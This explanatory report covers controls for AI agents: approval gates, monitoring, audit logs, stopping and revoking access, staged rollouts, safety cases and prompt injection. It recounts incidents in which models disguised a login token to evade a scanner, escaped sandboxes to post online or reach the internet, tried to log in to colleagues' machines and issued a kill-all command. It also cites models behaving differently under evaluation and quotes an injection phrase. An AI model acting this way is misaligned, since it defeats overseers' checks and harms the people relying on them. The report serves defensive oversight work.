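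The testers had less reason to be careful than real developers, because they were working in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs. Anthropic also benefits commercially when agents work for longer without interruption. Its data from real use supports the same conclusion, but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode or what they were working on.

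People seem to pay more attention to an agent's plans than to its individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read it. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which the user knows about, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts other work with a technical command.

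Many users also reduce how often the agent asks for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company may believe that a human approves the agent's actions when the employee has turned that approval off. Anthropic's auto mode sets aside the broadest rules for this reason.

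### From approving to watching

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they interrupt the agent more often. Blockchain News reports that in another Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next) that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%.

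One explanation is that experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The Decoder's coverage is more critical, emphasising that these users grant the agent much more freedom without intervening much more often. The figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, so they aren't enough to decide between these readings. Users who reach 750 sessions are also an unusual group, since anyone who found the agent unreliable has probably stopped using it.

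Watching an agent works best for short jobs. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, the median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and agents can now work for many hours.

Approval gates can also fail in long sessions, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. When a scanner blocked an attempt because it contained a login token, the model disguised the token so that the scanner no longer detected it. A reviewer who saw only one step could easily have approved it.

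OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed some earlier sessions with this and other new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

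Outside the AI companies, many organisations have dropped approval gates without adding much monitoring. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a production environment, or run a security investigation, with nobody checking its work. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

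These are managers' opinions of their own organisations, and the 70% figure includes both trivial and important approvals. The gap between 84% and 49% is more informative, because the same people were much less confident when asked a more precise question. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, told Zorz that organisations put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes".

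### Records that explain an action

To investigate an action, a company has to connect the person who started the work to the resulting change. OpenAI lists the minimum records, which for the $180 refund might look like this:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asked, which agent acted and for what task | An employee's login, the complaints agent and the complaint's number |
| The relevant context and policy | References to the complaint, the order and the refund rules then in force |
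| The action and its destination | A refund of $180 to the card that paid for the order |
| Approvals and enforcement decisions | Held at the $100 limit, then approved by the supervisor at 14:06 |
| The result | Paid at 14:07 |

Each record also needs an identifier that links it to the company's other security logs. Without one, the grocer might have complete logs of the agent's requests and of payments, but no way to tell which request led to which payment.

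Logs should record the result of an action separately from the attempt, because the attempt may fail. If the agent requested 50 suspicious refunds and the payment system refused them all, the grocer should still investigate but has no money to recover. The harness's log may show why the agent made the requests, but the grocer needs the payment system's log to tell whether anyone got paid.

The agent mustn't be able to change these records. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies therefore recommend running agents where they can't write to logs.

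The same prompt can lead to different actions, so running the agent again can't replace a log. Investigations are harder when several agents share a job, because each agent's log may cover only its own part. But the agencies warn that agents' logs can be enormous and repetitive, and keeping a full copy of every complaint would give the grocer a second store of customer data to protect. OpenAI suggests keeping references and details of decisions while minimising the sensitive content.

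### Stopping a task and revoking its access

OpenAI divides the response to an incident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Suppose the grocer discovers that an attacker's emails have been getting its agent to pay false refunds. The grocer would need to shut the agent down and separately revoke its credentials, because they remain valid after a shutdown.

| Operation | What it prevents | What may continue |
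|---|---|---|
| Stopping the task | Further decisions by that agent | Work by helper agents, and use of tokens that other services hold |
| Revoking a credential | New requests that use the credential | Payments already accepted, and anything the agent does with other credentials |

If the grocer only stops the agent, a helper agent may still have a valid token and keep making payments. If the grocer only revokes access to the payment system, the agent can still send emails. Either way, the payment system may still process refunds that it accepted earlier and placed in a queue. The grocer has to stop the agent, revoke its access and cancel the queue, then check in the payment system that no payments or refunds are still being processed. Credentials that expire within minutes make this easier, because any that the grocer overlooks will soon stop working.

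To contain the incident, the grocer closes the route the attacker used and checks whether its other agents read the same emails. OpenAI recommends removing only as much access as needed to contain the risk, so that useful work can continue. For example, the grocer might disable refunds but let the agent keep summarising complaints. OpenAI would let automated systems take containment steps the company has approved in advance, but leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people.

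Recovery means repairing what changed. The Five Eyes agencies advise companies to keep earlier versions of a system so that they can return to one known to work. This can restore a deleted file or a damaged database if a good copy exists. It can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger, and a refund that someone has withdrawn in cash is probably gone. A signed contract may bind the company even though no employee wanted it.

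OpenAI told a long-running model to post the results of a public programming contest only to an internal channel, but the model got around its sandbox and published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive world-record entries cited it. One entry came from another company's AI agent, which had found the submission and built on it. The disclosure was harmless, but leaked customer records would have been just as hard to take back.

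The last stage is to change the rules or tests that let the incident happen. OpenAI also recommends running drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempt to send out sensitive data. A company should decide beforehand who responds and what conditions must be met before the agent can restart. Otherwise the people who depend on the agent may press to switch it back on before anyone knows what went wrong.

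### OpenAI's rules for halting its own models

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a time limit for deciding what to do about a security alert. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert is about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

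The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop, whereas in June on-call staff had let a test continue even though they knew its agents were misusing an internal service. The rule still relies on staff following it. OpenAI says only that teams are "expected to pause the activity" once the half hour is up, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI halts the flagged process immediately at that point. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

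Within five weeks, an escape tested these arrangements. On 20 September an agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went out about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and that a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

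In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. A monitor or a person sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores earlier permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

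If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, every job that depends on it loses permission to continue. An agent therefore gains nothing by attacking it, but an ordinary fault could interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research. The company evidently prefers the risk of such an interruption to the risk of another failed stop like the one in September. Its public products use separate shutdown arrangements.

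Control Room cuts off the model's output, so the agent can't choose any further actions. That alone wouldn't end a program the agent had already started, or cancel a token it had passed to another service. The 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to intervene. Under the August rule, up to an hour could pass before that decision, about 100 times as long. Letting a monitor decide is faster. Control Room lets monitors pause a job directly, and the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

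The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order that a dangerous AI system be slowed down or shut down. Stan reports that some experts doubt this would work, because large models run across many data centres that may not all belong to one company. Control Room avoids part of this problem by requiring one system to approve every research job, but it can do this only on infrastructure that OpenAI controls.

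### What speed and volume leave for people to decide

The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Suppose a hijacked agent pays a false $100 refund every five seconds. In the two and a half hours that OpenAI needed in September, the agent would pay 1,800 refunds, or $180,000. A stop that took 35 seconds would limit the loss to $700, but only if someone noticed at once. The grocer's daily cap of $5,000 would end the payments after a little over four minutes, even if nobody noticed.

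People can't be the main safeguard against harm that happens this quickly. Anthropic's experiment suggests that they also aren't much use for approving hundreds of routine commands. A person who approves 97% of requests may mostly be there to take the blame if something goes wrong. A tested limit or an automated check will usually work better for routine commands.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though people in an experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. The situations differ because an engineer who reviews one important change a day can take half an hour over it, knows the system and will have to repair it if it breaks. The recommendation makes sense as long as such reviews stay rare, which is another reason to be strict about which actions a person has to review.

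People also have to decide what the automated checks do. At the grocer, someone must choose the $5,000 cap, decide which 20 requests the supervisor sees, and accept the risk from the other 380. Nandakumara argues that this person should be the business leader who approved the agent's use, and that the security team should be responsible for the agent's limits and for how quickly anyone can stop it. People have time to think about these decisions, and about whether to restart an agent after an incident. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

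## Rolling agents out in stages

The grocer's supervisor reviews the riskiest 20 refund requests a day. Eventually the grocer will want to raise the agent's $100 limit, send the supervisor fewer requests or let the agent handle other kinds of complaint. In a staged rollout, the grocer takes each of these steps only after collecting evidence from the one before. This evidence is much harder to collect for an agent than for ordinary software.

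### How software teams release a new version

Suppose a website's engineers have written a new version of the site. In a canary release, they send 1% of page requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. Both versions run at the same time on the same kind of traffic, so a busy afternoon or a network fault affects them about equally. If one version fails on a larger share of its requests, the difference in code is the most likely reason.

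With this much traffic, a serious fault shows up within a day. If the old version fails on 0.1% of requests and the new one is just as reliable, the engineers expect about 10 failures in the new version's 10,000 requests and would hardly ever see 30. They also set a rule beforehand, for instance that the system automatically sends all traffic back to the old version if the new one's error rate doubles, so the rollback works without anyone watching. If the error rate stays normal, the new version's share rises to perhaps 10%, then half, then all traffic.

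Agents produce much less evidence. An agent given 1% of the grocer's 1,000 daily refunds would handle ten a day, and if it got 0.5% of them wrong, it would make about one mistake every 20 days. The mistake would also be easy to miss. A failed page request appears in a log as an error, but the payment system would record a wrong refund as a success. Someone would have to read the customer's complaint to find out that the customer didn't deserve the money. Rollback is also less complete, because going back to the old agent doesn't recover what the new one has paid out.

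### Users, tasks, access and independence

A canary release mostly increases the number of users, whereas a company can expand an agent's role in four ways. The agent's earlier record doesn't fully cover any of them.

| What widens | Example at the grocer | What the earlier record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Users | From one city's customers to all customers | Complaints about products and couriers the first city doesn't have |
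| Tasks | From missing items to food that made someone ill | Whether the agent recognises a medical or legal problem |
| Access | From reading orders to paying refunds | What an attacker could do with the refund tool |
| Independence | From refunds with approval to refunds with later review | Mistakes that the approver would have stopped |

Adding users mostly produces more of the failures that already happen. Ten times as many customers should lead to roughly ten times as many wrong refunds, and the grocer can budget for that. But giving the agent more access can create new kinds of harm. An agent that can only draft replies can't issue a wrong refund, but it could if the grocer gave it permission to make payments. The grocer should work out the maximum completed effect again whenever it grants a new permission, even if the agent has never made a mistake.

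It also helps to expand the rollout one change at a time. If the grocer adds a second city and lets the agent handle spoiled food in the same week, and wrong refunds double that week, nobody can tell which change caused the increase.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping risk low until staff understand what the agent can't do. They also want builders to make sure an agent approved for low-risk tasks can't move on to riskier ones by itself. This means keeping the settings for each stage where the agent can't change them.

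### From observing to acting

A company can increase an agent's independence in four stages. The grocer might use the conditions below. The figures are invented, and a "serious" error is one that discloses a customer's data or pays someone who never placed an order.

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving up | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Records what it would do, while staff handle the complaint as usual | No serious error in 300 checked complaints | Not applicable |
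| Drafting | Writes a reply and suggests a refund, which an employee carries out | Fewer than 1% of 1,000 rechecked drafts are wrong, and staff catch most planted errors | A draft contains another customer's data |
| Acting with approval | Requests refunds, which wait for an employee's decision | Fewer than 1% of 1,000 rechecked refunds are wrong, and the daily cap passes its tests | A planted instruction leads to a refund request |
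| Acting with later review | Pays refunds under the cap, and staff check a random sample the next day | Not applicable | Any serious error, or more than 1% wrong in a month's sample |

Engineers often call the observing stage shadow mode. It is the safest stage for trying difficult complaints, because the agent's answers have no effect. When the agent and the employee disagree, the employee may be wrong, so someone else should judge both answers without knowing who gave which. Shadow mode can't show how the agent handles the results of its own actions, such as a customer who receives $4 and writes back to demand $40.

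At the drafting stage, the grocer judges the agent's accuracy by the corrections employees make to its drafts. But busy employees may send drafts without reading them, which makes the agent look more accurate than it is. The grocer can measure how often this happens by occasionally inserting a draft with a known mistake and counting how many employees notice.

The same problem is worse at the approval stage. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so a month of approved refunds may reflect the approvers' habits as much as the agent's judgement. A second person should recheck a random sample of refunds without seeing the first person's decisions, and only the rechecked refunds should count towards the agent's record.

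When staff review refunds afterwards, they should also count only the ones they check. If they check 50 of the day's 1,000 refunds, they add 50 to the agent's record. A lack of complaints is little evidence that the agent didn't overpay, because customers seldom report receiving too much money.

It should be easier to move an agent back a stage than to move it forward. The grocer expects some ordinary wrong refunds, so it can wait until their rate crosses a threshold before moving the agent back. If a planted instruction works even once, though, the grocer should return the agent to the previous stage immediately, because anyone who knows the wording can use it again. The agencies suggest setting rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which is the closest equivalent to a canary release's automatic rollback.

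OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends a "clear expansion gate". Before a company expands an agent's reach, OpenAI wants it to document how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. The company should also write down the pass mark before the trial starts, because a team that has spent six months on an agent will find it hard to decide afterwards that four serious errors were too many.

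### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

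*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. After 300 tasks without a failure, the bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a run of 300 tasks without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

| Clean tasks | Failure rate could be up to | Failures a day at 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
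| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An agent that completes 300 tasks without a failure may never fail, but an agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks would also have a 22% chance of completing all 300. A trial of that length can't reliably distinguish between the two, so the bound isn't a forecast of the agent's failure rate.

Failures raise the bound. With one failure it is about 4.7/*n*, so the agent needs roughly 470 tasks to support the same 1% bound. With five it is about 10.5/*n*. If the grocer rechecks 1,000 refunds and finds five wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be just over 1%.

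The grocer also can't ignore a failed trial and run another with the same agent. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-task trial, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one trial out of ten. If engineers change the agent after each failed trial, they can run a new trial on the new version, though a series of near misses is still a reason for suspicion.

The more harm a mistake would do, the lower the bound has to be. If an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and 1% go wrong at $40 each, the loss is $400 a day, which a medium-sized grocer may accept. Checking 300 refunds at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours. If a mistake would cost $1 million, even 30,000 clean tasks leave a possible expected loss of up to $100 per task, or $100,000 a day at 1,000 tasks a day. Checking those 30,000 tasks at the same speed would take 250 hours. For harms of that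 size, imposing and testing a limit that makes the mistake impossible takes far less work than checking enough tasks to rule it out.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is applying a staged rollout to medicine. In October 2026 the state let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

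If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. The next 400 patients get their prescriptions before a physician reviews them, so up to 12 could get a wrong one. After 500 cases without an error, the bound falls to 0.6%. If 10,000 more patients then used the service, up to 60 could get a wrong prescription, and the weekly sample would miss most of these unless it was large.

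These numbers look tolerable for most mistakes with acne cream, which cause a rash or do nothing, but less so for a rare, serious error. For example, doctors advise against some topical acne drugs during pregnancy. An AI that failed to ask about pregnancy once in 1,000 cases would have about a 60% chance of getting through the first 500 without making that mistake.

The pilot gives the agent more independence but keeps the task and the available drugs narrow, which is probably its best feature. However, its thresholds are based on the number of patients, which alone is no evidence of safety. They are useful only if the physicians' findings can delay the next stage. Bruce reports prices starting at $4.99 a month, which doesn't pay for much of a physician's time, so Nolla also has a commercial reason to reach that stage quickly.

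Utah had already tried AI on an easier task, renewing existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a phased pilot in which the AI may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle addictive drugs. Starting with renewals was sensible, and the state may have learned from the pilot how to supervise such a system. But the pilot tested another company's AI on another task, so its error rate doesn't show how often Nolla's AI will choose the wrong cream.

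### Where a pilot can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trial tasks are a fair sample of the later ones. Companies usually break this assumption because low-risk tasks are the right place to start. Suppose 90% of the grocer's complaints are routine and the agent fails on 0.1% of those, but on 5% of the difficult ones. A pilot of 300 routine complaints would have a 74% chance of showing no failures. Across all complaints, the agent would fail 0.59% of the time, almost six times as often as on routine ones. The grocer can avoid underestimating the failure rate by keeping a separate record for each kind of complaint, or by drawing the shadow-mode sample from all of them.

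The tasks also have to be independent. If a refrigerated van breaks down, 40 customers may complain about the same warm milk, and an agent that handles one complaint correctly will probably handle them all correctly. If 300 complaints come from only 30 incidents, the effective number of tasks may be close to 30, which gives a bound of 10%.

Attackers are a bigger problem, because their behaviour depends on the rollout. A fraudster who discovers during the pilot that certain wording gets a refund approved has little reason to use it while an employee checks every payment and the limit is $100. Waiting until the grocer relaxes both is more profitable, so the agent's record would stay clean until shortly after its promotion. Even if no fraudster is waiting, 300 honest complaints don't show how the agent handles dishonest ones. The grocer needs people to attack the agent at each stage, and caps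 based on the most it could stand to lose in a day, in case those people miss something.

The agent may also behave differently in a test. The Five Eyes agencies point out that developers optimise agents to do well on important tests, and that agents may change their behaviour when they appear to be under evaluation, even if they are not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists models' awareness of evaluation among the problems with fixed tests. OpenAI also monitors models in training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour, but acknowledges that each of these methods has limitations.

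A pilot on real work reduces this problem but does not remove it. At the approval stage, an agent can usually tell that someone will check its request, because the harness reports that the request is waiting. With later review, the grocer can choose which refunds to check after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot tell which complaints will be checked. A clean sample from later review is better evidence of how the agent acts when nobody is checking. The agencies also advise testers to vary the timing of evaluations and whether other agents are present. For an agent that pays $4 refunds, easy pilot tasks are probably a greater source of error than awareness of testing. For a model that can attack its own sandbox, awareness of testing may be the greater source.

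### What restarts the evidence

An agent's track record covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and tasks. OpenAI advises companies to review a deployment again when an agent gets new tools, new data access, more autonomy or a new execution environment. If an update gives an existing connection a new ability, such as changing records it could previously only read, OpenAI recommends blocking that ability until the person responsible has reviewed it.

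OpenAI accepts a similar duty for its own models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that under EU rules the company must review the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

A new model invalidates the most evidence. One example is the long-running model that published its contest results on GitHub. The contest's instructions asked for this, but the sandbox blocked access to GitHub. According to OpenAI, earlier models facing the same obstacle gave up on that part of the task, while the new one spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox and found one. A long clean record from the earlier models would have been accurate but would have given no warning of this.

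When the grocer replaces the model, the payment system's cap limits the new agent exactly as it limited the old one, so the grocer only has to confirm that the settings haven't changed. But the grocer can only guess how much the record of the old agent's judgement applies to the new one, even if the models are similar.

The grocer can at least make the restart quicker. It can keep the complaints that staff have checked and run the new model on them with a fake payment system. Staff have already worked out the right answers, so testing a few thousand cases takes very little of their time. The test shows whether the new model does worse on old problems, but not how it handles new ones. The grocer can then send 5% of live complaints to the new model and the rest to the old one, which is a canary release in the original sense.

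These shortcuts don't help much with rare failures. At 50 checks a day, the grocer would need 600 days to check 30,000 refunds. Models are improving so fast that the grocer would almost certainly have replaced its model several times by then. Few companies will ever have direct statistical evidence that their current agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks.

### The long-running model

A staged rollout let OpenAI catch behaviour in its long-running model that existing evaluations had missed. The company had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model got around its sandbox to post on GitHub and disguised a login token to get past a scanner. OpenAI then paused access.

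Before restoring it, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. The company reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to retain them. It also added the monitor that follows a whole session and made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

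When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards still missed some unwanted actions. In one case, the model unnecessarily started a second coding session with the normal protections switched off. In another, it logged in to other machines its user controlled and tried to log in to some that belonged to colleagues. In a third, it issued a command to kill every program it could on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI's low severity rating is reasonable for the damage done, but the damage was small partly because the kill command and the attempts to log in to colleagues' machines failed.

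In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had restored limited access several weeks earlier and had seen no serious circumvention since. The replays only weakly support that decision. OpenAI notes that a replay may not lead to the same misbehaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the copy of the environment is imperfect. A clean replay can therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model happened to do something else. Even 30 clean replays would not rule out a failure rate of up to 10%. The weeks of monitored use are better evidence, and limited access was a proportionate response to it.

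The pause also worked only because OpenAI was willing to use it. The rollout was narrow only in that few people could use the model. The model could still work for hours without anyone stepping in, and its results ended up in public, where the company couldn't take them back. Restricting a pilot to employees limits how many people give the agent tasks, but doesn't by itself limit whom the agent can affect.

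OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The good results in the weeks since access resumed came from staff use under a new monitor, so they were not evidence about how agents would behave in a test environment that lacked such monitoring.

### Reviews between stages

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a rule that both a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞 describes the stages as follows ("alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend).

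| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees' real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations generally | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

The number of users grows at each stage, but the model's access to OpenAI's systems doesn't. During staff use, a model can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Members of the public can't give it access to any of OpenAI's own systems. A badly behaved model could therefore do more damage to OpenAI in the second stage than in the third, and the company monitors all staff use of its frontier models.

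Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can detect bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI also replays records of employees' coding sessions to see how the new model would act in them. These tests are less artificial than ordinary ones because the tasks come from real work.

Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests, including automated attacks, and publishes the results. For its most capable models it also brings in outside testers, and it reviews the alerts from staff use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. That review makes the rollout conditional, because evidence from staff use informs the decision to release. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short.

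OpenAI would like the documents behind such decisions to become safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use nearly the same definition and add that the argument must be defensible. The method comes from industries where an accident can kill many people.

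The grocer could write a small safety case for its refund agent:

- **Claim:** the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 a day.
- **Argument:** every refund goes through the payment system, which refuses anything above the cap.
- **Evidence:** the results of last week's tests, and a list of every account the agent can use.
- **Context:** the case holds only while the agent has no other way to give customers money.

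A safety case improves on a checklist because a critic can challenge each part of it. For example, someone might point out that the agent can also issue gift vouchers through a different system, and the claim would then be false even though every test passed. A safety case can also cover harms too rare for the rule of three, because it can rely on a tested limit instead of tens of thousands of clean tasks.

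In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An aircraft type may fly for decades with much the same design, so its safety case can draw on a long record, while a frontier model is often obsolete before its record is long enough to provide much evidence of safety.

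A safety case also depends on who judges it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI considered its rulebook outdated and was rewriting it. The arrangements OpenAI described in November still include both the advisory group and the board committee, so the company that profits from releasing a model still decides whether to release it.

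Outside assessors could make the reviews more independent. On 16 November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin examining its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Assessors who see only what the company selects can check the argument they are given, but may miss something like the gift vouchers.

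A grocer can't hire METR to evaluate its agent, but it can choose who decides whether the agent has met the conditions for the next stage. That person should not be the manager whose budget improves when the agent takes over refunds.

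## Where agents differ from ordinary software

Engineers developed sandboxes, access limits and canary releases for ordinary software, which is easier to control than an agent in several ways. For example, the small program that calculates delivery charges on the grocer's website follows a written specification and keeps its instructions separate from whatever customers type. A modest set of tests covers the cases that matter, and a developer can patch any flaw that turns up. A website made of sound programs will usually be sound too. These points have exceptions even for ordinary software, but they are much less true of agents.

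### Specifications and tests

The specification for the delivery program might set a delivery fee of $5 for orders under $40 and no fee for all others. If the program charges $5 for delivering a $60 order, it is wrong. A developer can enter the same order, see the same error and find the line of code responsible.

The refund agent's instructions are less precise. They may require it to settle complaints fairly without specifying what a customer should get for ice cream that arrived half melted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the pursuit of underspecified objectives among the features that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems. It is also the main reason to use an agent, because if the grocer could write down every rule for refunds, an ordinary program could apply them.

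An agent's output also varies from run to run, so if a developer reruns a complaint and the agent gives the correct refund, the fault may still be there.

This makes agents harder to test than ordinary software. A few orders, such as $39.99 and $40.00, are enough to test the delivery program because it treats everything below $40 alike, but nobody knows how to sort complaints into groups that an agent will treat alike. The agencies warn that agent evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. They say this makes it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security.

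Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a model that anyone can download, says that scores on its hacking tests depend as much on the harness as on the model, because the tools, the prompt and the number of steps allowed all change the score. A company that builds its own harness therefore can't assume that the model supplier's scores apply to its agent.

### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

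Software has long had a problem with data being run as instructions. The best-known case involves SQL, a language for querying databases. Suppose the grocer's website lets staff look up orders by surname, and builds each query by pasting the surname into a line of SQL. An attacker can enter text that ends the query early and adds a command to list every customer. The database runs the command because nothing in the query marks which part came from the developer.

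This is SQL injection, which developers can prevent with parameterised queries. The developer sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats anything in the blank as a surname, even if it is an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that comparing the two is dangerous, though they look alike. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published the analysis in December 2025. In one example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate for interview. The model has no equivalent of the blank, so it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next.

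Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to prioritize genuine instructions, or scan the CV for suspicious phrases. Labels and training make attacks harder, but they rely on the model to separate data from instructions, and nothing in the model enforces that separation. Scanning for known phrases is even weaker, since an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in many ways.

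David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy problem can be fixed. For example, the consulting firm whose shared agent gave a contractor the wrong document could check the contractor's permissions as well as the agent's. But no comparable check stops a model from following instructions in text it has read.

David C recommends that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This design rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The grocer's customers can ask for refunds but can't grant them, so under a strict reading, an agent that has read a customer's email could only submit a request for the payment system or an employee to decide. Letting the agent pay small refunds itself is an exception to the rule, and the cap limits how much that exception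 can cost.

### What attack competitions have found

Competitions have tested the argument about prompt injection in practice. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large one with several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents built on 13 leading models.

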